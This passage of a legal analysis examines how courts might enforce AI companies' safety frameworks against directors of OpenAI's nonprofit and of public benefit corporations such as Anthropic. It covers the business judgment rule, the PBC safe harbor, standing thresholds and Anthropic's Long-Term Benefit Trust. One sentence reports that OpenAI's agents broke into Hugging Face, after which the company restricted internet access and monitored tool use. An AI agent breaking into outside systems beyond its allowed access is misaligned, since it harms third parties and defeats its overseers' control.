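*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) concerned a severance package worth more than $100 million that Disney paid its departing president. Delaware's Supreme Court criticised the board's process but said that ideals of good corporate governance do not determine whether directors are liable. A safety framework that goes beyond legal requirements looks like such an ideal, at least when directors carelessly fall short of it.

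The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, took a similar approach in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). Hackers had used software from the company SolarWinds to break into its customers' systems, and stockholders accused the directors of failing to oversee cybersecurity. The court dismissed the claim, noting that the directors had not let the company break the law and that official guidance on cybersecurity did not count as law for this purpose. A policy that the company wrote for itself is unlikely to count either, since even a regulator's guidance did not.

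Knowingly breaking a rule is more serious. In *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), stockholders of the chip maker Maxim had approved a plan that required the company to price executives' stock options at no less than the market price on the grant date. The directors allegedly backdated the options to days when the price was lower and told stockholders they had followed the plan. The Court of Chancery ruled that deliberately violating the plan and lying about it would be bad faith, and let the case continue.

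A critic of an AI release could use this decision if directors knew that a model fell short of the framework but told investors that it complied. The comparison is imperfect because Maxim's stockholders had voted for the plan, so the directors had no authority to depart from it. OpenAI and Anthropic can change their frameworks without a stockholder vote.

In *UniSuper v. News Corp* (2005), investors sued over a policy that a board had announced publicly. News Corp wanted its investors to approve a move from Australia to Delaware. According to the investors, it promised them a board policy under which any new takeover defence would expire after a year unless stockholders voted to keep it. They approved the move, and the board later extended a takeover defence without a vote. The Court of Chancery accepted that boards can usually revoke their policies, but it let the investors pursue a claim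 that News Corp had made a contract with them. Their case depended on the alleged exchange of their votes for the policy, since publishing the policy would not have been enough.

### Promises to the public and the freedom to revise them

Supporters of enforcement can argue that the companies have, in effect, told the public that their frameworks are how they carry out their missions. The OpenAI Charter sets out the principles OpenAI says it uses to pursue its mission, and the Preparedness Framework turns the Charter's concern for safety into tests and safeguards. The public cannot attend board meetings or see confidential test results, so published commitments are one of the few ways it can judge whether directors are doing their job. The public has little protection if a company can use a commitment to reassure regulators and recruit staff, then dismiss it in court as just a policy.

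That argument is morally powerful, but public promises often have no legal force. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but Boston 25 News reported that the words were not legally binding even there. The public is also in a weaker position than News Corp's investors, who had given their votes in return for the company's promise.

Boards also need to be able to change their methods quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access and to monitor all internal uses of those models that involve tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If a company's framework were part of its purpose, it might have to amend its certificate before making such changes, and opponents could sue over whether each change was an improvement.

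Making every promise binding could also lead companies to promise less. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company can be penalised for breaking under California law, is narrower than its Preparedness Framework. For example, in the Preparedness Framework OpenAI says it will work with outside testers in some circumstances, but in the newer document it says only that it "may" seek outside input. This difference is what one would expect from a company trying to limit its liability, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it, such as the law's limited scope.

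These are good reasons to let a board revise its framework, but they do not justify ignoring it. If OpenAI's directors thought the missing safeguard against biological weapons was unnecessary, they could have the framework changed, publish the new version and defend it. In the example, the company left the rule in place and released the model without the safeguard. A court could accept that the framework was never part of the legal purpose and still ask why the directors let the company advertise a safeguard they knew was missing.

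## How far courts defer to the directors of a charity

Even if a safety framework is not part of a charity's legal purpose, a critic can still accuse the directors of doing their job badly. Such a claim against the OpenAI Foundation's directors would have to overcome the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted properly if they were informed, free of conflicts and in good faith. Judges developed the rule for businesses, but they apply most of it to charities too.

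### How the business judgment rule works

Delaware courts distinguish the standard of conduct, which is how directors ought to behave, from the standard of review, which is how closely a judge will check. The Court of Chancery used these terms in *In re Trados* (2013), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*. Directors ought to be careful, but under a lenient standard of review the judge does not ask whether more careful directors would have decided differently.

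When an attorney general challenges a decision by a charity's board in Delaware, the court's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The court checks that the board made a decision. A deliberate choice to do nothing counts, but a failure to consider the matter does not.
2. It presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was best for the charity.
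3. The attorney general can rebut this presumption by showing that most of the directors had a personal stake or divided loyalties, that they acted in bad faith, or that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves.
4. If the presumption survives, the court upholds any decision with a rational purpose. If it does not, the directors must prove that the decision was entirely fair to the charity, in both the process and the result.

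Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of a railcar-leasing company approved its sale at a two-hour meeting without studying the agreement, and Delaware's Supreme Court held that they had not informed themselves. Delaware lets a corporation's certificate excuse directors from damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Even if the certificate excuses them, a court can still block the decision.

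Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) also lists an intermediate standard called enhanced scrutiny. Courts use it mainly when a board resists a takeover or sells the company, so it is unlikely to apply to the release of a model.

Courts defer to directors partly because judges are not experts in running organisations. A judge reviewing an AI release would have to reassess biological tests and guesses about rival companies, perhaps years later and knowing what happened next.

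### The Kirby foundation

Delaware's leading case on charity directors arose from a family dispute over control of a foundation. Fred Kirby ran the foundation, which his grandfather had created in 1931. Its certificate required at least three members, who elected the directors, but Fred was the only member for eleven years. He then secretly made his wife and four children members. When his brother and sisters, who were directors, tried to replace the new members, Fred's side of the family voted the siblings off the board.

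Delaware's attorney general joined the siblings' lawsuit and also challenged a large share swap. The foundation had 80% of its assets in Alleghany, which Fred chaired, and tax law required it to sell most of that stake. The foundation traded the shares to Alleghany for American Express stock. All four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany shares, and two sat on Alleghany's board.

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost entirely forbids trustees to do business with themselves. Justice Walsh instead applied corporate principles, because the founder had chosen to create a corporation rather than a trust. He wrote that a court "cannot second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions made by charitable fiduciaries". But he added that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect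 its assets", which directors of an ordinary business do not have. The limit on acts that pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals follows from this duty.

The directors had a conflict of interest, so the share swap had to meet the test of entire fairness. It passed because the foundation's lawyer had bargained for over a month and obtained the market price, while any other buyer would probably have demanded a discount. The court also let Fred's family keep control, since nobody had proved that his conduct cost the foundation money or enriched him.

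Fred's eleven years as sole member show that a rule is easier to enforce when it is in the certificate. The court found that he had violated the certificate and that a timely lawsuit to make him appoint more members would have succeeded, even without evidence of harm to the foundation. The claim failed only because he had since appointed them. If the three-member rule had been a policy that Fred could change himself, the siblings would have needed to show disloyalty or a threat to the charity, as someone challenging a breach of a safety framework must.

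### The committees that never met

The business judgment rule offers little protection to directors who do not supervise at all. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School* (1974), patients sued trustees of Sibley Memorial Hospital, a charity in Washington, DC. The hospital's board had created finance and investment committees in 1960, but neither met until 1971. The treasurer managed the money almost alone and left much of it in bank accounts that paid little or no interest. One account that paid no interest usually held more than $250,000 and once grew to nearly $1 million. Several trustees held positions at the banks that benefited.

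In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries*, Judge Gesell (1974) rejected the patients' conspiracy claim for lack of proof but held that the trustees had breached their duties. Like the judges in the later Kirby case, he applied corporate rules rather than trust rules, so the trustees could delegate investment decisions to the treasurer but still had to supervise him. He explained that relying on an expert helps a director understand the expert's reports but does not excuse the director from reading them. A director who lets someone else's mismanagement go unchecked commits a separate wrong.

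Gesell set out four ways in which the trustee of a charitable hospital could breach these duties. One was failing to supervise staff while sitting on a committee responsible for their work. Two others were hiding a conflict of interest when the hospital did business with the trustee's other organisations, and taking part in the decision to do that business. The last was any other failure to act honestly, in good faith and with reasonable care.

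Gesell imposed mild remedies. He removed nobody and awarded no damages, partly because the defendants were a small part of the board, had not profited personally and had begun to correct the problem. He ordered the hospital to adopt a written investment policy, review its accounts against that policy and disclose its dealings with banks connected to its trustees, and he required new trustees to read his opinion.

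A Delaware court would not have to follow this decision by a federal trial judge in Washington, though *Oberly* cited it with approval. OpenAI's closest parallel to Sibley's investment committee is its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If SSC members never asked for test results before a dangerous release, their position would resemble that of the trustees on Sibley's committee.

### The hospital whose board wanted to sell

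A New York case shows how much the outcome can depend on the standard of review. Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital was a renowned specialist hospital founded in 1869. In 1999, its board agreed to sell its buildings for $41 million to a cancer hospital and a property developer. The board planned to close the hospital and spend much of the money on clinics in underserved parts of the city.

New York law requires a charity to get a court's approval before it sells substantially all its assets. The charity must show that the terms are fair and reasonable and that the sale will promote its purposes. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), Justice Fried refused to approve a hospital's sale. The board had received an attractive offer, decided to sell without first concluding that the hospital could not survive, and then developed a new mission to justify the sale. Two directors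 did not know that the board's financial adviser would earn 1% of the price if a sale went through. The adviser also gave the board misleading accounts of offers from two hospital groups that would have kept the hospital open. One of those groups, Lenox Hill, took over the hospital the following year and promised to continue it on the same site.

About six months before this ruling, the same judge had dismissed a lawsuit by the hospital's surgeons over the sale plan because they had no right to bring it. As Fried recalled in *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear, & Throat Hosp* (2006), he added that he could not have found the board's decision irrational, in bad faith or a violation of the business judgment rule. Under that rule, the board needed only a rational decision, whereas the approval law required it to prove that the sale served the hospital's purposes. The comparison is not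 exact, because the rival offers came later and the second hearing produced much more evidence.

No comparable law requires OpenAI's nonprofit to get court approval before its subsidiary releases a model. An attorney general who relied on the New York case would therefore have its reasoning but not the law that gave the judge so much power. The purpose in the hospital's certificate, treating particular illnesses, was also much clearer than benefiting all of humanity.

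### Whether directors owe a duty of obedience

Fried based part of his decision on a "duty of obedience", which requires a charity's directors to be faithful to its purposes. He wrote that turning away from the central mission should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort". *The Tax-Exempt Board Fiduciary Duties in the Context of Evaluating Strategic Alternatives*, in Becker's ASC Review, singled out this part of the ruling because earlier disputes over hospital sales had usually been about low prices or directors who profited.

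Lawyers disagree about whether directors owe a separate duty to follow the charity's purpose. Supporters of the duty argue that purpose matters more in a charity than in a business. A business can switch from making shoes to making software if that earns more for its stockholders, but a charity that changes its purpose abandons the reason people gave it money. A charity also has no stockholders to replace a board that strays from its purpose. Opponents reply that loyalty to a charity already means loyalty to its purpose, so a third duty would only cause confusion. They also worry that judges will use it to hold charities to their founders' plans, although the law often allows a board to amend the purpose for the future.

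The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations (2021) treats faithfulness to the charity's purposes as part of the duties of loyalty and care, rather than as a separately named duty. Directors must act in a way they reasonably believe serves the charity in light of those purposes.

Whether obedience is a separate duty or part of loyalty could affect a close case. If it is separate, an attorney general can argue that a release was inconsistent with the mission whatever the directors believed, but if it is part of loyalty, their reasonable belief matters. Delaware's approach in *Oberly* falls between the two, because the court defers to directors' judgement but still sets aside an act that clearly threatens the charity's goals.

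Neither version makes a framework a charitable purpose. Some lawyers extend the duty of obedience to a charity's bylaws and other governing documents. That would help a critic only if the nonprofit's own board had adopted the framework as a binding rule.

### California's rule for charity directors

California law is stricter than Delaware law about the care a charity's directors must take. Section 5231 of California's Corporations Code requires them to act in good faith, in what they believe to be the charity's best interests, and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, "including reasonable inquiry". They may rely on reports from competent staff, experts and committees, but must ask questions when the circumstances call for it. In Delaware, an attorney general would generally have to show gross negligence rather than a lack of ordinary prudence.

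The section also gives directors who meet its standard unusually broad protection from personal liability, even for actions that "exceed or defeat a public or charitable purpose" to which the charity's assets are dedicated. This protection does not cover self-dealing, which California regulates separately. It also does not make the protected actions lawful, so the attorney general could still ask a court to stop them.

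The section applies directly only to charities incorporated in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, so a court would normally judge its directors by Delaware's standard.

### Two boards that depart from a framework

Suppose two charities each control an AI company, and each company is about to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each company's framework requires a safeguard that its model lacks. Both charities' boards have the power to halt the release, but neither board uses it.

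The informed board receives the risk report a week before the release. Its directors question the scientists, learn that the release would break the framework, and discuss instead giving the model only to hospitals for three months. They accept the estimate that an immediate release would save 2,000 lives and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths. They record why they think the benefits justify the risk. None of them owns shares in the company or works for it.

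A Delaware court would probably uphold this decision under the business judgment rule. The directors made a choice, informed themselves and had nothing to gain, and their calculation gave the release a rational purpose. Breaking the framework does not by itself show bad faith, because directors can honestly conclude that a policy is wrong for a particular case. A judge who thought waiting was wiser would still have to defer to the directors.

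But the rule supports no conclusion stronger than "probably". If the chance of an outbreak were 1 in 10, the release could exceed the charity's powers however carefully the board had discussed it. The directors would lose their protection if emails showed that they had really acted to protect the share price. And since they know that the safeguard is missing, they cannot let the company keep telling the public that it is in place. If a law required the safeguard, the minutes of their discussion would help to prove that they knowingly broke that law.

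If the chief executive approves the release without telling the board about the test results, and the directors learn of it from the news, the board has made no decision for the business judgment rule to protect, so the question becomes why the directors did not know.

If the directors had set up a sensible system for reporting serious risks and the chief executive deliberately bypassed it, they would probably not be liable, though the chief executive might be. They are much more likely to be liable if nobody had arranged for such reports to reach them. Delaware requires bad faith for this kind of claim, such as making no real attempt to monitor a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream had killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors because, according to the complaint, the board had no process for monitoring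 food safety. Preventing misuse is arguably as central to a company building dangerous AI models as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

The framework is therefore more useful against an uninformed board than an informed one, because only an informed board can explain why it departed from the framework's requirements. The framework identified the danger, the test and the necessary safeguard, so uninformed directors can hardly argue that they did not know what to ask.

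The rule's main safety benefit comes before release, because a board that has to read the report and write down its reasons may decide to wait. Once the model is out, the public faces the same danger from both releases, so a critic might object that the rule rewards paperwork.

Even a strong case might not reach court. Attorneys general rarely interfere with nonprofit hospital boards except over blatant misconduct, according to The Hastings Center's *Ethics and Trusteeship for Health Care*. An attorney general with limited staff would be more likely to pursue directors who never considered the risk than those who made a debatable judgement about it.

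### Directors who sit on both boards

The informed board in the example had no ties to the company, but when OpenAI's restructuring took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors were also directors of OpenAI Group.

In *Oberly*, Walsh treated sitting on both boards as a source of conflict. Two of the foundation's directors had stayed away from the Alleghany board meeting that approved the share swap, but this did not remove their conflict, because they still voted on the swap for the foundation. By the same reasoning, a director of both OpenAI bodies would not remove a conflict by abstaining at the company and then voting at the Foundation.

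A seat on both boards might not be enough to rebut the presumption, for two reasons. The Kirby foundation and Alleghany were on opposite sides of a sale, so a better price for one was a worse price for the other. A model release is not a sale between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group's directors must also consider only the mission in safety decisions, so their two roles should not formally conflict. A director who also held valuable shares in the company, or depended on it for a salary, would have a much clearer conflict.

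If most of the directors who declined to halt a release had such conflicts, they could have to prove that their decision was fair to the charity. That burden could decide the case, because nobody can establish whether the chance of an outbreak is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 400. This uncertainty protects the directors under the business judgment rule but counts against them under entire fairness, where they have to persuade the court that the release served the mission.

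Directors who serve on both boards also find it harder to plead ignorance. A director who saw the risk report at a company meeting cannot credibly claim that nobody told the Foundation's board about it.

The Foundation could reduce these problems by leaving the decision to directors without a stake in the company. The SSC could make the decision if its members had no such stake. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may qualify, since he does not sit on the company's board. *Oberly* suggests that approval by an independent committee would put the burden of proof back on the attorney general. The court would still examine the approval more closely than it would in an ordinary business, because the directors have a special duty to the charity's goals. *Oberly* left open how much more closely.

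## The balancing duty of public benefit corporation directors in Delaware

The directors of OpenAI Group and Anthropic run businesses, so a court would not judge them by the rules for charities. Their duty to the public comes from *Public Benefit Corporations*, a short part of Delaware's corporation statute. Section 365 covers what directors must balance and how far the law protects them when someone challenges how they did it. Section 366 requires the company to report on its public benefit, and section 367 limits who can sue.

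### Three interests with no ranking

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of the people affected and the named public benefit. It does not rank them or assign them weights, although OpenAI Group's certificate excludes stockholders' interests from safety decisions. In the example of the model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, each interest gives directors reasons both for and against launching it. The people affected include patients waiting for new drugs as well as everyone an outbreak could kill. Stockholders would gain from an early launch but could lose everything after a disaster.

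Directors can face heavy financial pressure. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of that was due within a year. Directors with such commitments could honestly give a lot of weight to the revenue from a new model.

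### The safe harbor and the first decision on it

Under section 365(b), a PBC's directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If the model in the example caused an outbreak, the victims' families might sue the company for negligence, but they could not sue its directors for failing to balance their interests. The PBC sections give the attorney general no role either.

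The rest of section 365(b) is a safe harbor, a rule that protects directors who meet its conditions. When a decision involves the balance, a director satisfies the duties owed to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition greatly favors directors, because they need to show only that some sensible person could agree with them, even if most would not.

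Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but no court there ruled on the duties of PBC directors until July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, which finances international students and was short of cash in early 2025, as Reed Smith explained. Two existing investors offered money on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The board formed an independent committee to negotiate, and the committee accepted. Other stockholders then sued, mainly because they thought the committee had not properly checked whether others would offer better terms.

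Under the 1986 decision *Revlon*, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this duty does not apply to a PBC, whose directors have to balance all three interests even in a sale. He applied the safe harbor and dismissed the case. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco concluded that informed, disinterested PBC boards with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". The three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which worked on Anthropic's listing, but the outcome of the case supports their conclusion.

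Cook suggested that a stricter test, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might apply when a PBC sells control, but he did not decide whether it does. Releasing a model is not a sale of control, so the test would probably be of little help to a critic of a release.

### A framework breach under the safe harbor

Suppose the company in the example is a PBC with the same public benefit as Anthropic, and its board approves the release without the safeguard its framework requires. Following the company's own policies is not a condition of the safe harbor, so the breach matters only if it helps show that the decision failed one of the actual conditions.

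Like the business judgment rule, the safe harbor protects only decisions, so directors cannot rely on it if the chief executive never told them about the release.

The directors' decision must be **informed**. The framework helps a critic most on this condition, as it does against a charity's board, because directors who never asked for the test results would struggle to show that they were informed. But a board that read the results, learned of the breach and considered releasing the model only to hospitals would meet the condition. The statute does not define "informed", and a court would probably borrow the business judgment rule's standard of gross negligence.

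As Simmerman and colleagues explained, the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* lost partly because they attacked only the committee's work on the stockholders' financial interests and did not challenge the balance as a whole. A plaintiff who complained only about safety could face the same objection. The best answer is that directors cannot weigh three interests if they know nothing about one of them.

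Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest in a balancing decision unless it would do so in an ordinary company. This protects the many technology directors whose valuable shares might seem to bias them towards profit. In ordinary companies, courts usually welcome directors who own stock because it aligns them with the other owners. To show that a director was not disinterested, a critic would need something more specific, such as a bonus that the chief executive receives only if the model launches by December.

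Cook interpreted the last condition, sound judgment, as a ban on waste, which in corporate law means giving away the company's assets for so little that no sensible businessperson would call the exchange fair. The decision easily passes if the chance of an outbreak is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 400.

At 1 in 10, the answer depends on how literally a court takes Cook's interpretation. In ordinary English, nobody of sound judgment would approve 100,000 expected deaths to save 2,000 people. But a release that earns the company billions of dollars is not waste in the usual sense, because the loss falls on outsiders. Cook was considering a financing and had no reason to address this. A later court could hold that ignoring two of the three interests is beyond sound judgment however much money the decision makes, which would better fit the statute's purpose. Until a court does so, even a reckless release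 has a plausible defence under the safe harbor.

A charity's directors would be more exposed at 1 in 10 than a PBC's, because *Oberly v. Kirby* lets a court set aside an act that clearly threatens the charity's goals, and the PBC sections contain no such limit.

### Damages after the 2020 amendments

Falling outside the safe harbor does not necessarily mean that a director has breached a duty, and a director who has breached one may still owe no damages. The wording of the three interests directors must balance is the same today as in the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), but in 2020 Delaware's legislature changed the consequences of failing to balance them.

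Since 2020, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict of interest has not counted as bad faith or disloyalty for two purposes. One is the clause in most certificates of incorporation that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness, and the other is the law on when a company may cover its directors' legal costs. Directors now have this protection unless the certificate removes it, whereas before 2020 the certificate had to grant it.

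Read literally, the rule protects even directors who refuse to balance. Suppose the directors wrote to one another that public safety was not their problem and approved the release without discussing it. Deliberately ignoring a known duty is normally bad faith, yet under section 365(c) these directors would apparently owe no damages if they had no conflict and the certificate contained the usual clause. A judge might resist that result, but the words "no failure" are hard to read as excluding deliberate failures.

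The rule covers only monetary liability, so a court could still order the company to withdraw the model. It also covers only the balancing duty. Directors could still be acting in bad faith if they knowingly let the company break a statute, lied to investors about a missing safeguard or made no attempt to monitor a central risk. A critic with evidence of any of these would do better to allege bad faith than a breach of the balancing duty.

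### The benefit statement

Under section 366, a PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success.

A safety framework could serve as one of the standards. If Anthropic's board chose the Responsible Scaling Policy, the next statement would have to report facts about how well the company had followed it, and a statement that left out a release lacking a required safeguard would be misleading. Choosing the policy as a standard would not make it binding, but a stockholder could use the statement to show what the board regarded as success. Directors who knowingly approved a false statement would risk a separate claim for misleading their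 stockholders.

The weakness is that the board chooses the standards. It could measure the company's benefit to humanity by the number of hospitals that use its models and never mention biological weapons. The company does not have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Nevada's yearly outside assessment and Anthropic's own schedule of public risk reports are both stricter as written.

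### How a listing changes who can sue

Under Section 367, plaintiffs may sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, individually or together, a minimum stake on the day the lawsuit begins. For a private company, the minimum is 2% of the outstanding shares. For a company listed on a national exchange, it is the lesser of 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, so the dollar figure applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

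In March 2026, OpenAI was a private company valued at $852 billion, 2% of which is about $17 billion. Anthropic's last private valuation was $965 billion in May, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), which cited CNBC. Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion.

| Company | Value | 2% of value | Smallest stake that can sue |
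|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private, March 2026 | $852 billion | $17.04 billion | $17.04 billion |
| Anthropic, private, May 2026 | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, listed, November 2026 | $1.1 trillion | $22 billion | $2 million |

The private figures are approximate, because the statute counts shares and a private company's classes of shares can differ in value. Still, the listing made the minimum stake nearly 10,000 times smaller. At $83 a share, $2 million is 24,097 shares, so 250 people with 100 shares each could sue together. Before the listing, only a very large investor or a coalition of investors could have sued. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. But both also do business with the company and might not want to sue it.

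If OpenAI listed at $852 billion, the minimum shareholding needed to sue would also fall, from about $17 billion to $2 million. The former employee in the example, who could do nothing as an outsider, might then be able to sue with a few colleagues who had kept their shares.

Stockholders who reach the minimum still face other obstacles. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the disputed decision was made, so an activist could not buy shares after a dangerous release and then sue over it. The stockholder must also ask the board to bring the case first, or show why asking would be pointless. A stake's value can also change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, when 17,938 shares were enough to meet the minimum. At the offer price, the same holding would be worth only about $1.5 million. News of a reckless release could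 lower the share price and push a group below the minimum as it prepared to sue.

Since 2020, the minimum shareholding has applied to every kind of lawsuit over the balancing duty. The earlier section, headed "Derivative suits" in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), covered lawsuits brought on the company's behalf. The minimum does not apply to claims about other duties, so someone with a single share could still sue the directors for deliberately ignoring a legal requirement.

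### Whether the duty is only a permission

Critics have good reason to call the balancing duty nearly unenforceable. The public cannot sue, the safe harbor protects almost any considered decision, and directors rarely face damages. Since the 2020 amendments, a company can also give up its PBC status with an ordinary majority vote of stockholders instead of a special vote, unless its certificate requires more. Delaware's courts issued no decision on the duty in the 13 years before *Drakes Landing*, and the stockholders who brought that case were worried about money. No court has yet ruled on a complaint that a PBC's directors neglected the public.

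Defenders reply that the duty is valuable mainly because it lets directors put safety ahead of profit without losing a lawsuit to their own investors, not because it gives outsiders a way to challenge the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties, whereas a PBC's board could have refused.

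*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision, illustrates what the directors of an ordinary company may not do. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should run it for the benefit of the economy as a whole, even if Meta itself earns less. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company. Morris James' *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg, et al* (2024) calls this rule the "single-firm model".

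According to LexPlug's summary of *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster treated harm to outsiders as a matter for lawmakers and regulators, and discussed PBCs as one way for investors and founders to choose a different arrangement. Meta's directors could hold back a dangerous model to protect Meta from lawsuits or a ruined reputation, but they would be on weak legal ground if they did it purely to protect the public at stockholders' expense. Because Anthropic is a PBC, its directors could openly give protecting the public as their reason.

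Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states the balancing duty and the company's public benefit on its cover. The filing warns that pursuing this purpose could lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported. A buyer who read that warning would find it hard to complain later about a three-month delay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company is a public benefit corporation.

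On the day of Anthropic's listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Delaware law would protect him and the board if they kept that promise and the share price fell.

The defenders are right about this permission, but they can overstate how much it adds. The business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that delays a product for almost any sensible business reason. PBC status makes the biggest difference when a board admits that it is giving up profit for the public's sake, or when it turns down a high bid from a buyer it considers careless. The safe harbor covers both directors who wait three months for the safeguard and directors who release the model at once, as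 long as they are informed and have no conflict of interest. Since the law leaves that choice to the directors, who chooses them matters more than how the duty is worded.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence that choice. Its five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to understand subjects such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds a single special share, called Class T, which pays nothing and cannot be sold by the trustees. The share lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who hold four of the board's seven seats.

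The trust's majority is less secure than it looks because the trust elects only three of the seven directors on its own. It also nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Other stockholders elect the remaining three. The seven co-founders dominate those elections because they hold another special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A comparison of the S-1 drafts in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) shows that the first draft did not include this founder share.

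Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release the model in the example without the safeguard that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. The trust has several ways to respond:

- It can use the consultation and approval rights that the policy gives it.
- It can urge the Class T directors to stop the release. Four votes out of seven would be enough.
- It can replace the three directors it fully controls if they refuse.

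The trust cannot halt the release or dismiss the chief executive. It also cannot give its directors orders, because they owe the same balancing duty as the rest of the board and may decide that an early release is better. If the director in the disputed seat sided with the founders, the trust would lose the vote four to three, and replacing its own three directors would not change the result. Replacing directors also takes time, and the model might be public before the new ones joined the board.

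Advance warning would help. Under the certificate in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). An ordinary release might not trigger that rule, because letting customers use a model on Anthropic's own computers is probably not a transfer.

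The trust's power may not be permanent either. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and expected the founders to run the company for a long time. He described the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, but that judgement is about the people chosen as trustees and may not apply to future ones.

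Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but people outside the company have no evident way to make the trustees use their powers. A customer, a former employee without shares or a person harmed by a model cannot require the trust to replace a director. In October 2026, the agreement that governs the trust was not public, so outsiders could not read the trustees' full duties.

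The trust, which exists to protect Anthropic's mission, also probably could not sue over the balancing duty unless stockholders with enough ordinary shares joined it. Its one Class T share is far less than 2% of Anthropic's stock, and because nobody can sell that share, it has no obvious market value to count towards the $2 million.

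## The commitments OpenAI gave two attorneys general

Anthropic chose its own arrangements for checking its board, but OpenAI had to negotiate some of its arrangements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have sued to block its 2025 restructuring. Each attorney general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, several of which govern how OpenAI makes safety decisions.

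California's list of commitments is in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI's nonprofit and Attorney General Rob Bonta, dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, after a year-long review for which she hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The two states' lists largely match, and Not for Private Gain counted 20 concessions.

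OpenAI Group is not a party to the memorandum, although many of the commitments describe what it will do. The nonprofit therefore has to use its control to make the company comply. The nonprofit also agreed in the memorandum that it holds charitable assets in California, so it would struggle to argue later that Bonta has no authority over it because it is a Delaware charity.

### The mission, the OpenAI Charter and the directors' duties

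Paragraph 3 requires OpenAI Group to have the same mission as the nonprofit, which keeps the mission in its certificate "as of the Recapitalization". Those words fix the nonprofit's mission as it stood on the day of the restructuring but do not bar the nonprofit from amending it later. In its announcement, the Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A court would not have to accept that description, but it comes from an office that can enforce the mission.

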